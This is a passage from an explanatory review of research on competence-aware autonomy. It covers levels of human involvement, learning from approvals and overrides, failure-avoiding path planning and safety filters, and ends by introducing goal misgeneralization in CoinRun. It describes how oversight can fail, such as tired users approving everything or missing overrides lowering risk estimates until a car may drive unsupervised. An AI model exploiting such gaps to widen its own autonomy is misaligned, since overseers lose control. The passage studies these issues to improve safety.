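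*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could not ask questions but received missing information from a simulated user partway through the task. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the share of tasks where at least one of three attempts succeeded rose from 40% to 78% when the information came a tenth of the way through. With complete instructions, it was 80%. In a separate test where agents could ask but the user volunteered nothing, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

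The simulated user always knew what was missing, but a real helper first has to notice that the agent is working from a wrong assumption. This is easier if the agent states its assumptions as it goes. For example, if a car displays "delivery van ahead, continuing", a passenger can object even though the car hasn't detected a reason to ask.

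## Planning how much human involvement each step needs

A passenger can object to "delivery van ahead, continuing" only while watching the display, and few passengers will watch it for a whole journey. It would help if the car asked for attention only where it needs it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, makes this decision part of the car's planning. For each action, a competence-aware system also picks one of four levels of autonomy:

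| Level | What happens | Feedback from the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The human carries out the action | None |
| Approval first | The agent proposes an action and waits | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | The agent acts while the human watches | An override, or nothing |
| Unsupervised | The agent acts and nobody has to watch | Usually nothing |

At the approval level, the agent has to come up with the action itself, whereas the oracle supplied it in the 2018 and 2020 games.

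### Finding the least costly way to a goal

The planning starts from a stochastic shortest path problem. This is like finding the best route on a map when the traveller can't be sure where each move will lead. The problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and one or more goal states. C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. If V(s) is the expected total cost of getting from s to a goal, and the agent's policy picks a in s, then

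V(s) = C(s, a) + the sum over all s′ of T(s, a, s′) × V(s′).

The best policy makes V as small as possible. Suppose a robot's goal is behind a door that sticks, each push takes a minute, and half of all pushes work. If V is the average time to get through, then V = 1 + 0.5 × V, so V is two minutes. The robot should keep pushing unless a detour takes less than two minutes.

The method needs at least one policy that is certain to reach the goal eventually. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) prove in *Competence-Aware Systems*, the longer journal version, that human involvement can violate this condition. If an agent may act only with approval and the human refuses everything, the agent never reaches the goal. Including a level where the human takes control solves the problem, as long as the human can complete any task.

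### Three models in one plan

A competence-aware system combines three models. The domain model is the stochastic shortest path problem itself, with no human in it.

The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy, specifies which of them the agent may use for each action in each state, and gives the added penalty for using each level, such as the wait for a free remote operator. Basich and colleagues give several reasons to restrict the levels, such as a law against self-driving in school zones or snow that impairs the car's sensors. The model can also rule out human control, for example when the driver is drowsy.

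The feedback model predicts how likely the human is to approve, refuse or override, how much helping would burden the human, and where the system would end up if the human took over.

In the combined problem, a state consists of the situation and the level the agent used last, and an action consists of what to do and at which level. With four levels, the planner has four times as many states and actions. The state includes the previous level because a person who has been supervising the car may understand what it is doing and be less likely to override it. The planner can also apply a small penalty for changing levels, which discourages the back-and-forth switching that the 2019 handover rule allows.

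### What can happen at each level

Write T(s′) for the probability that the agent's own attempt leads to s′, and H(s′) for the probability that the human's action does. The probability of ending up in s′ is then:

- **Human control:** H(s′)
- **Approval first:** P(approval) × T(s′) + P(refusal) × [s′ = s]
- **Supervised:** P(no override) × T(s′) + P(override) × H(s′)
- **Unsupervised:** T(s′)

The bracket [s′ = s] equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. It is needed because a refused agent stays where it is. In the 2022 version, the human supervises approved actions and may also override an unsupervised agent, though such overrides should be rare.

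Take a delivery robot whose planning model registers only whether a door is open or closed. Suppose 80% of the closed doors are light, and the human lets the robot open them. The other 20% are heavy, and the human refuses or takes over. The door and the percentages are invented, while the costs are those that Basich and colleagues used in a driving simulation: 10 for human control, 2 for requesting approval, 3 more for a refusal, 1 for supervision and 10 more for an override. If the human opens the door after a refusal, the expected costs are:

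| Level | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 10 | 10 |
| Approval first | 2 + 0.2 × (3 + 10) | 4.6 |
| Supervised | 1 + 0.2 × 10 | 3 |
| Unsupervised, according to the robot's model | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is misleading. Basich and colleagues assume that the domain model is accurate only where the human would let the agent act by itself, so the robot's model may not include what happens when it pushes a heavy door. If pushing a heavy door does damage worth 100, the true expected cost of acting unsupervised is 20. The planner would still choose to act unsupervised, so something outside the planner has to rule that option out.

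Of the other three levels, supervision has the lowest cost. Approval becomes a better option when the robot has a good alternative after a refusal. If it can use another door at an extra cost of 1, the cost of approval is 2 + 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 2.8, slightly less than that of supervision.

With the equation for approval, the planner could keep asking about the same heavy door after a refusal. The robot is still in the same situation, and the model may give a second request the same chance of success as the first. The driving simulation avoids this because a refused agent has to choose a different action.

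### Learning from approvals, refusals and overrides

The human's responses are unknown at first, so in the experiments the system started by treating all possible responses as equally likely. For the robot at the door, a 50% chance of refusal gives the approval level an expected cost of 8.5, which is less than the 10 for human control, so the robot asks for approval. Each response then becomes a training example, with the situation, the action and the level as inputs and the response as the label. If the human refuses four of the first 20 requests, a simple count puts the chance of refusal at 20%, and the expected cost falls to 4.6.

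These answers don't tell the robot how often the human would override it under supervision. To find out, it has to try that level. A reinforcement learning agent would normally experiment, but a competence-aware system has to ask first, a rule the papers call gated exploration. It picks a level next to one it may already use, favouring levels with a low expected cost. If it doesn't yet have permission to use that level for this action in this situation, it asks the human and adds the level only if they agree. For example, a car that is rarely overridden when passing parked vehicles in daylight and light traffic might ask to do so unsupervised under those conditions.

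If the human would allow every level on the initial list, the agent can never use a level the human would forbid, because the human must consent to each addition. This guarantee is only as good as the human's judgement, since someone who overestimates the robot can permit it to open heavy doors unsupervised.

The rule also only adds levels, so it cannot withdraw permission if the robot's gripper wears out. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents, can withdraw permission. An agent moves up a level on a skill only if there is evidence that it performs the skill well and a recorded human authorisation. If quality drops, the system moves the skill back down without waiting for a human.

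### What the convergence result promises

Basich and colleagues define the system's competence for an action in a given state as the level with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the human responds. They prove that the system eventually settles on this level everywhere, if four conditions hold:

- The human's responses in each case follow fixed probabilities, and earlier responses don't affect later ones.
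- The system keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
- The system can reach the best level from its initial permissions by moving between neighbouring levels that the human would allow.
- It stops exploring once further feedback has almost no expected value.

The first condition is doubtful for someone still getting to know the system. Basich and colleagues reply that people's responses should stabilize as they watch it work, provided its abilities don't change. The third condition can fail if, for example, a busy office worker is happy to approve requests or to let the robot work by itself, but has no time to supervise it. The robot would then never get from approval to unsupervised operation, because supervision lies between them.

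"Competence" here describes the human and the machine together. If the human is overcautious, even a capable robot will have low competence, and the system can converge perfectly on having the human do nearly everything.

### Tests on simulated roads

In the 2022 paper's first driving test, a car planned trips on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. At first it could not act unsupervised at intersections or when its lane was blocked. The simulated humans had fixed rules, such as taking over if the car tried to pass an obstruction on a single-lane road. Three of them followed their rules at least 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. A fourth started at 60% and improved by 10 percentage points per trip.

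With all four humans, the car learned to use the best level in every state it could reach, though the 80% human had to give roughly twice as much feedback as the others first. On one fixed route, fewer than 40 responses were enough for the car to clearly outperform one that always drove under supervision and ignored the human when planning. Without the competence model, the amount of human feedback kept growing at a steady rate. The car also learned to take routes that required less help.

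In the second test, the car had to pass a parked vehicle by driving into the oncoming lane. The team left out the approval level because asking before every move could be impractical or even dangerous when decisions come within seconds of each other. The car needed slightly more than 100 overrides to learn the best level in all reachable states.

The simulation made the task easier in two ways. Apart from random noise, the simulated humans either always allowed an action in a given situation or always stopped it, so the best level was always human control or unsupervised operation. The two middle levels only helped the car learn which of those was right. The simulation also granted permission for unsupervised operation automatically when the estimated chance of an override was below 15% in the first test and 5% in the second, so no person had to judge whether the car was ready.

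Data from a prototype self-driving car suggest that real people are harder to predict. Basich and colleagues measured how three types of override by two safety drivers correlated with 11 features from the car's model. One feature had a correlation of −0.15 with one type of override for the first driver and 0.26 for the second. They state that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in either direction, though their table includes one of −0.55 for the second driver. Most of the other correlations were weak, so the model probably lacked some of what the drivers were responding to.

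### When feedback looks inconsistent

A human's consistent decisions can look erratic to a robot whose model lacks a feature the human uses to decide. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) treat this apparent inconsistency as a sign of a missing feature. For example, a robot that registers only "closed door" may receive approval half the time and refusals the other half. If it adds door size to its model, it may find that the human approves every light door and refuses every heavy one.

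The method looks for a state and action where the system can't predict any response with enough confidence, despite having seen them together often (at least 30 times in the experiment). It then checks which unused features correlate with the responses and trains a new feedback model that includes the most promising one. If predictions improve enough on data held back from training, it keeps the feature. A single "closed door" state then becomes several, such as "closed light door" and "closed heavy door", and the robot can learn a different level of human involvement for each.

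In the earlier example, distinguishing light doors from heavy ones lowers the expected cost per door from 3 to 2 once the robot may open light doors unsupervised. The robot opens the light doors at no cost, and the human opens the heavy ones at a cost of 10. Distinguishing them requires no extra work from the human, because the method reuses responses the robot already has.

The team tested the method on a simulated campus with doors and crosswalks. The simulated human based decisions on visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. The robot started without these features, and the team added misleading clues, such as a building where door colour matched door size exactly. When the robot made deliveries between random rooms, it found the right features and used the best level in nearly 100% of states. When it repeated the same delivery, it never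 found the missing crosswalk feature, because it crossed only one crosswalk and had nothing to compare it with. It still did much better than a robot with a fixed model, which used the best level in less than 40% of the states it visited.

*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021), by the same group, ran a similar simulation for 200 deliveries. The share of states with the best level rose from about 93% to roughly 100%. It started high because most states contain no obstacle, and the robot already had the right level in those. In a small physical test, a wheeled robot first took the shortest path and needed help with a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it still tried another pull door because it wasn't yet sure that door type explained the refusals. It then chose a longer path with only push doors.

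In the 2022 driving tests, the simulated people took over for reasons unrelated to the car's abilities. One took over when the car was holding up traffic, and another when it was snowing. A car that could add features to its model learned to predict these people with less feedback than a car with a fixed model. In the test with the parked vehicle, the car with the fixed model often handed over control even when the person would have let it drive. It then received no further feedback that could correct the mistake.

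### What an agent without the sensor can't learn

Refinement works only if the system already has access to the missing feature but its planner isn't using it. Basich and colleagues prove that the method eventually resolves every inconsistent state if the system has access to all the features the human uses, the human is consistent enough, and every case keeps recurring. The 2019 handover method has the same requirement.

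The agents in the 2018 and 2020 games had no feature for bad fruit or copper pipes, so refinement would have had no feature to add. A robot that can't detect the size of a door will keep getting both approvals and refusals. It can still settle on the best level for "closed door" as a whole, but it will then ask about or hand over many doors it could have opened itself.

A substitute sometimes helps when the robot can't measure a feature. In the 2021 simulation, it learned to use the time of day in place of pedestrian traffic. Basich and colleagues warn that a substitute can cause errors elsewhere if the connection doesn't hold, as might happen on a public holiday.

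The human can also compensate for a missing sensor by restricting the agent. A robot that can't detect black ice can still obey a rule against crossing a certain pavement unsupervised in winter, even if it doesn't know the reason for the rule.

Rare blind spots are a more serious problem, even when the sensor exists. In the earlier example, one in 50 apparent white vans is an ambulance. If the supervising human always takes over for ambulances, the planner predicts "no override" with 98% confidence, and nothing looks inconsistent. A human who chose at random between overriding and doing nothing 5% of the time would accidentally override slightly more often than this. The 2% override rate is also below both limits for unsupervised operation in the driving tests, so the automatic permission step would let the car drive past apparent white vans by itself, including the ambulances.

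### Later models and current agents

The 2022 model assumes that the system can always identify its current state, but an agent affected by aliasing may not be able to. If a car can't distinguish an ambulance from an ordinary van, it also can't determine which of the two an override applies to. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the model to partly hidden states. It also covers several human operators with different abilities and feedback about what a person expects the system to do next.

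Other researchers have stopped assuming that the human has fixed habits. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) treats fatigue and skill as hidden factors that the system has to estimate. This approach outperformed conventional ones in a simulation and a computer game. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) drops the fixed list of levels. Its planner tracks who has the initiative and how responsive the human is, so it can account for how a request now may affect the person's attention later. The paper is short and reports no test results.

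Agents built on language models use similar levels, but people usually set these levels in advance. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, most agents in commercial use let a human step in at certain points. Some wait for approval before important actions, some show their results for review afterwards, and some stop only when they detect a risk, such as an action that can't be undone. Operators can set these rules for each task and tool.

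*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists five levels of autonomy according to the user's role. For the level where the user mainly approves actions, it leaves open how to prevent users from losing interest and approving without thinking. A competence-aware system is vulnerable to this because it learns from approvals. If a tired user accepts everything, the system will raise its estimate of how much it can be trusted to do.

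A lack of overrides is equally ambiguous, since the agent may be doing well or nobody may be watching. Banik and Hovakimyan estimate the chance of an override as a weighted average of the previous estimate and what the human just did. With a weight of 0.9 on the previous estimate, ten steps without an override reduce it from 20% to about 7%. In the driving tests, a drop like that could have allowed the car to drive unsupervised. Banik and Hovakimyan recommend that when the estimate falls below a certain limit, the machine stop relying on the human to step in and consider alerting them.

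## Planning routes that avoid likely failures

A person supervising a robot can prevent a failure only while paying attention. If the robot can predict where it is likely to fail, it can take another route without supervision. Its planner then has to weigh the risk of each route against the time a detour takes.

### Cost, limit or ban

Suppose a delivery robot can take a 2-minute path with a 10% chance of getting stuck, and somebody needs 30 minutes to free it. A 4-minute detour has a 1% chance of the same failure. The expected times are:

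- **Short path:** 2 + 0.10 × 30 = 5 minutes
- **Detour:** 4 + 0.01 × 30 = 4.3 minutes

The detour is better on average, even though the short path is usually faster. The two routes are equally good on average when 2 + 30p = 4.3, where p is the short path's chance of failure, so the break-even value of p is about 7.7%. The better choice also depends on the recovery time. With a 10% chance of failure on the short path, the detour is worthwhile only if freeing the robot takes more than about 22 minutes.

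*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) builds this calculation into a stochastic shortest path problem. Each path leads either to its end point or to a failure state, which the robot can leave only through a recovery action with its own cost.

The paper also describes planners that keep the chance of a collision below a limit set by the user. With a limit of 5%, the robot in the example takes the detour even if somebody could free it within a minute. The detour would then take about 4 minutes on average, and the other route 2.1. A limit makes more sense for failures that are hard to express in minutes, such as hitting a person. It applies to the whole route, so small risks add up. Five stretches with an independent 2% risk each give a total risk of 9.6%, which is over the 5% limit.

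A simpler method is a ban, where the planner removes every place whose predicted risk is above a threshold and searches the rest of the map. But the threshold applies to each place separately. A 5% threshold allows a route with five 2% risks but excludes a route with a single 6% risk, even though the second route has a lower total risk.

All of these methods need the present risk of failure, which is usually lower than the blind-spot probability. In the earlier conversion, a blind-spot probability of 0.9 became a present risk of 9%, which would give the short path an expected time of 4.7 minutes. A planner that used 0.9 directly would calculate 29 minutes and accept almost any detour.

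### Predicting failure from camera images

The robot in Rabiee and colleagues' experiments estimates distances by comparing the images from two cameras. This works poorly on surfaces without texture and on reflective ones, so the robot may drive into a plain wall or stop for an obstacle that isn't there. The system predicts and avoids such failures in four steps:

1. A neural network examines small patches of the image and flags those where the distance estimate is probably wrong. Its training labels come from a depth camera that is only occasionally available, so no human has to label images.
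2. A second model uses the flagged patches to predict whether navigation will fail. One part looks at all the patches in their original positions and another looks at each patch separately. The prediction counts only if the second part also finds a likely cause. This model learns from the moments just before a human operator had to step in.
3. A Bayesian update combines the prediction with the existing estimate for that path.
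4. The planner recalculates the best route.

Separating the first two steps helps because real failures are rare. A network trained to predict failure directly from whole images did about as well in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

The update in the third step uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)):

new estimate = old estimate + prediction − starting value.

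If every path starts with a 1% chance of failure and the model predicts 30% for one of them, the estimate for that path rises to 30%. A second 30% prediction raises it to about 95%, because the update treats the two predictions as independent evidence of a risk far above 1%. But two views of the same mirror may share the same error, so the estimate can rise too fast. The robot also skips the update unless the predicted chance is above the starting value, so predictions of 1% or less don't lower the estimate for a path that the model has wrongly flagged. If the robot then avoids the path, it collects no further evidence about it.

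Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that counts past failures on each path. They tested both in three places new to the robot: a simulated city, an indoor maze, and a whole floor of a building, where the real robot drove more than 1.5 kilometres. The failure counts in the table are calculated from the number of failures each planner avoided.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed, with prediction | Completed, with counting | Failures, with prediction | Failures, with counting |
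|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100 | 97% | 83% | 3 | 17 |
| Indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 0 | 4 |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0 | 4 |

The drop from 17 failures to 3 is a reduction of 82%, which is probably the basis for the paper's claim of more than 80% fewer failures. The comparison favours prediction because a planner that counts failures has to fail on a path before it can learn to avoid it. After enough trips through the same building, that planner should avoid failures almost as well. The figure therefore shows how many failures prediction can prevent while a robot is still learning a new building.

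Avoiding failures took little extra time. On the simulated tasks that both planners completed, the predictive planner's trips took as long on average as those of a planner given the true failure probabilities from the start.

The predictor correctly identified more than 70% of the failures a human could fix and more than 70% of those that ended the task. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from the training examples. The method also relies on the danger being visible. A camera image can show a mirror even if the distance estimate is wrong, but no part of the image would reveal an ambulance that looks exactly like a van.

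### Rejecting paths through unfamiliar regions

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) bans risky routes instead of penalising them. Its simulated lunar vehicle uses a model that learned to recognise terrain such as craters and bumpy ground. In the tests, the vehicle also meets astronauts, ladders and a habitat, none of which were in the training images.

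To find unfamiliar regions, the system hides one segment of the camera image at a time and has a network fill it in. The network learned from familiar scenes, so it reconstructs a patch of lunar soil well and a ladder badly. The system converts the reconstruction error into a competency score between 0 and 1. The planner then samples possible paths and rejects any whose lowest score is below a threshold. It picks the remaining path that makes the best progress towards the goal. If no path is left, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away from the unfamiliar region.

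The team also tested simpler versions. Some always backed up and turned instead of comparing paths. Some used a score for the whole image that estimates the chance that the model has classified the scene correctly. Each version made 50 trips.

| Score used | Response | Reached goal in time | Ran out of time | Collided at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 38% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 90% | 4% |
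| Regions | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Regions | Reject paths | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 12% | 2% |
| Both | Reject paths | 100% | 0% | 4% |

With only the whole-image score, the vehicle rarely collided but hardly ever arrived. A low score showed that something in view was unfamiliar but not where it was, so the vehicle backed away from the entire scene. With regional scores, even simply backing up and turning worked well. The differences among the last four rows are small, since a single trip accounts for 2 percentage points.

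Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to risk. Rabiee and colleagues' second model learns which perception errors lead to failure, whereas this planner treats every unfamiliar object as a danger. Like other forms of novelty detection, the planner would miss the ambulance.

### Planning around a wrong model

Sometimes a robot perceives its surroundings correctly but is wrong about what its actions will do. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, a method that plans around these errors without correcting the robot's model. After each action, the robot compares the result with the model's prediction. If they differ, it gives that action a very high penalty in that state and plans again.

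The team scaled the cost of every ordinary step to at most 1. Repeating a step known to be wrong adds a penalty equal to the number of states in the problem. A route that visits every state once can't cost more than that, so the planner repeats a wrong step only when the robot has no other route.

In one test, a real robot arm tried to carry a dumbbell over an obstacle because its model treated the dumbbell as light, but it could not lift the weight high enough. CMAX marked the upward movements as incorrectly modelled and had the arm carry the dumbbell behind the obstacle instead, which took 36 steps compared with 26 for a light block. In a simulated task, the robot had to push a box past obstacles missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, close to the 17 for a planner with an accurate model. Two methods that tried to learn a correction to the model succeeded in 3 and 10,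 because they needed too many trials to learn it.

In large problems, the robot can't try every combination of state and action, so CMAX also penalises the same action in nearby states. If this neighbourhood is too large, the robot avoids actions that would have worked and takes long detours, but if it is too small, the robot has to repeat nearly the same mistake many times. The same trade-off applies when a blind-spot predictor extends a few labels to similar observations.

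CMAX needs the robot to make each kind of mistake at least once. That is acceptable when an arm fails to lift a dumbbell, but not when a car fails to give way to an ambulance.

### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar terrain

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different kind of mistake, where the designer's instructions leave something out. In its example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly, with a preference for dirt over grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer never sets a penalty for it. When the robot meets lava in the real world, it may drive straight through if it follows its reward literally.

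Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. On maps without lava, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the designer could have meant either. The robot samples possible rewards that fit the training maps, scores each step by the lowest value any of them gives it, and chooses the path with the highest total.

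For example, suppose each cell of dirt has a reward of −1, and the sampled rewards for an unfamiliar cell are 2, −1 and −10. A short route crosses four cells of dirt and two unfamiliar ones, while a detour crosses 12 cells of dirt. The average reward of an unfamiliar cell is −3, so the short route has an expected total of −10, which is better than the detour's −12. In the worst case, the short route totals −24, so the robot takes the detour.

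In simulated grid worlds, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even without a specific feature for lava, as long as the robots' raw sensor readings differed between lava and other terrain. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. The inference in inverse reward design also became harder, because it is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of the sensor readings, and a reward based on the classifier's labels isn't one.

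Worst-case planning can also make a robot avoid good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest using its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. A milder approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected reward. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), risk-averse planning cut the variance of the reward almost in half when the agent was very uncertain about what the designer wanted.

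### Looking ahead to the point of no return

Some states are worth avoiding even though nothing has gone wrong yet. If a robot arm tilts a vase beyond its balance point, the vase is still whole, but the arm can no longer save it. Safety filters are designed to act before that point. The robot's usual policy chooses an action, and the filter predicts the result and replaces the action if it would bring the robot too close to an unavoidable failure.

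The filter calculates a safety value V for each state:

V(s) = the smaller of l(s) and the highest V(s′) that any action can reach.

Here l(s) is negative if state s is a failure, and s′ is the next state. V(s) is the lowest value of l that the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(s) is negative, the robot can't avoid failure. The same calculation produces a fallback policy, which always takes the action that leads to the highest V(s′).

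*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this idea to robots with cameras. It uses a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change after each action. The filter is only as reliable as those predictions, and the world model can wrongly predict a harmless outcome for an action that wasn't in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore trains an ensemble of models to make the same predictions and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure. As a result, the fallback policy also avoids situations the world model can't predict.

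In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. An ordinary filter reduced this to 30% and the uncertainty-aware filter to 20%, while the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. Another version of the uncertainty-aware filter, which also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty, lowered the failure rate to 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished. With that version, the robot succeeded in only 54% of runs, compared with 58% without a filter.

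The team set the disagreement threshold using data the models had not trained on, so that familiar situations would rarely exceed it. In a test with a simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

### When the warning comes on arrival

Ensembles miss errors that all their members share, and so do filters that rely on ensemble disagreement. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a simulated car on normal ground and then added a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was equally low inside and outside the zone, so the uncertainty-aware filter did not intervene and the car hit an obstacle.

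Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. It uses the recent errors to set a margin around the next prediction and judges the action by the lowest safety value within that margin. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction errors rose sharply, the margin grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. In a test where a real robot arm threw a tomato into a bin and the researchers delayed the camera images, the filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best alternative.

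But this filter reacts only after a surprise, so its warning comes too late if the surprise is itself the accident. It helped the car because the slippery ground began some distance before the obstacle.

A late warning also makes a detour less attractive. In the opening example, suppose the robot discovers the 10% risk after driving 1.5 minutes along the 2-minute path. Continuing takes an expected 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 minutes, while turning back and taking the detour takes 1.5 + 4.3 = 5.8 minutes if the way back is safe. Turning back now saves time on average only if the chance of failure is above about 17.7%, whereas at the start the detour saves time above 7.7%.

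*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a vision-language model is confident at first but becomes less certain as the robot approaches. Its system replans when observations no longer fit the beliefs behind the current plan, when the next action looks unsafe, or when the plan runs out. Pohland and Tomlin found that their vehicle sometimes hits obstacles it can no longer see, because it has a narrow field of vision and no visual memory.

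### When no route is clear

CMAX is guaranteed to reach its goal only if there is always a route that avoids the steps the robot already knows its model gets wrong. *CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) tested what happens when there isn't one, using a simulated racetrack with icy patches that were missing from the robot's model. Once on the ice, the robot marked one action after another as wrongly predicted until it had no good way off. With CMAX, the robot finished 200 laps in only 2 of 10 trials.

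CMAX++ records what each wrongly predicted step actually led to and how far from the goal that left the robot. The planner can then use the step again if it is still the best option, even though the model predicts its result wrongly. The robot finished all 200 laps in all 10 trials. It was slower than CMAX in the early laps because it needed time to learn these distances. A third version, which switched between the two methods, was faster than either. As with CMAX, the robot learns by making mistakes, so it has to be able to survive them.

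If a robot can't safely experiment, it has to decide which danger is the least serious. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) uses a language model to make this decision for robots in a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital. Given a description of each flagged region, such as a wet floor or a queue of customers, the model judges whether the robot should go around it. The model also compares regions in pairs to pick the worse one. The planner combines these answers into a ranking and searches for the route that best respects it. If every route crosses a flagged region, the robot crosses the one ranked least serious.

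Comparison with a planner that treats all regions alike shows why the ranking matters. That planner took a detour in 66.7% of the problems that didn't call for one, compared with about 38% for Endo and colleagues' planner. The planner without a ranking also crossed a region that should always be off limits, such as the floor under a worker on a ladder, in 25% of the problems that contained one, because it treated a wet floor as equally bad. Endo and colleagues' planner crossed such regions in at most 6.5% of these problems in any of the three environments.

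Most of the remaining detours came from poor descriptions. When the researchers gave the language model accurate descriptions they had written, needless detours fell to 5.6%. A more capable language model didn't solve the problem. It agreed better with the researchers about which of two regions was worse, but it made the robot avoid 91% of regions, compared with 82% for the smaller model. In one case, it assumed that a dry floor had a film of water too thin to see.

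The ranking has its own weakness, because the planner accepts a detour of any length once the model labels a region as worth avoiding. Using an expected cost instead would stop the robot from spending an hour to avoid a small puddle.

### When stopping is dangerous

A delivery robot that finds no safe route can usually stop and wait. But a drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts, and a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new danger. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method that looks for safe places to stop before the robot needs one.

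During normal operation, a vision-language model searches the camera images for places that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model lists possible dangers, such as flying too close to people or into high temperatures. These models can take several seconds to answer, which is too slow in an emergency. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, a fast planner only has to find a path to one of the stored places while avoiding the listed dangers.

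To recognise a danger quickly, the system measures how similar the description of a place is to each item on the list. It flags the place if the description is much closer to any item than descriptions from safe trips were. It can therefore accept a ladder but reject a person on a ladder, even though nobody was injured in its earlier data. On data from a real four-legged robot, the best version had a balanced accuracy of 90% (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe descriptions). Two other versions, which differed only in the model that measured similarity, reached 73% and 66%.

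The stored places aren't always safe either. In a simulated city, the vision-language model sometimes suggested landing spots close to people or cars. Conditions can also change after the system stores a place, so the planner has to check it for dangers before the robot goes there.

### When the robot freezes

A strict ban can leave a robot with nowhere to go even if there is no real danger. Suppose a route has 20 stretches of road, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms on the route is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even with three routes that share no stretches, all three are blocked about 26% of the time. A planner that uses expected costs would still choose one of them.

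Freezing can also be a deliberate choice. In one version of inverse reward design, the robot compares every option with staying where it is, so it stays put when it is very unsure what the designer wants. This is reasonable if somebody will notice and help, and if the stopped robot doesn't create a hazard, such as a blocked fire exit.

A good fallback moves the robot to a position from which it can continue. In a simulated test with a robot arm, Cao and Bansal disturbed the timing of the world model's predictions. The filter from Seo and colleagues had the lowest failure rate, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter pulled the arm back from a vase until the safety value recovered, then returned control to the usual policy. Some of these runs also went unfinished because the usual policy had never learned to carry on after an interruption.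 Training that policy from the positions where the fallback leaves the arm might help. Cao and Bansal note that an unfinished task does less harm than a broken vase, since the robot can try again.

The planner can also treat a request for help as one more route. In the opening example, suppose a remote operator needs one minute to respond and lowers the chance of getting stuck on the short path to 2%. The expected time is then 1 + 2 + 0.02 × 30 = 3.6 minutes, less than the detour's 4.3. This works only if the robot asks before it gets stuck.

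## Why agents often ask too late

A robot needs a trigger that responds early if it is to ask for help before it gets stuck. A blind-spot predictor learns when to respond from a helper's labels, but the labels take time to collect and may not exist for a new environment. Many systems therefore use a signal that doesn't require labels of the agent's errors, such as the agent's uncertainty about its next action or an anomaly detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. These signals miss confident errors, and experiments with a simple video game show that they can also respond at the wrong time.

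### A coin in the wrong place

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent receives 10 points for the coin and nothing if it hits a monster or runs out of time. In every training level, the coin is at the far right, so an agent that learns to run right does as well as one that looks for the coin. In the test levels, the coin is in a random place, and the agent often jumps over it and keeps running. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent is still skilled but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

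The team trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places and used it as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose one action for it. The team tested seven triggers and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

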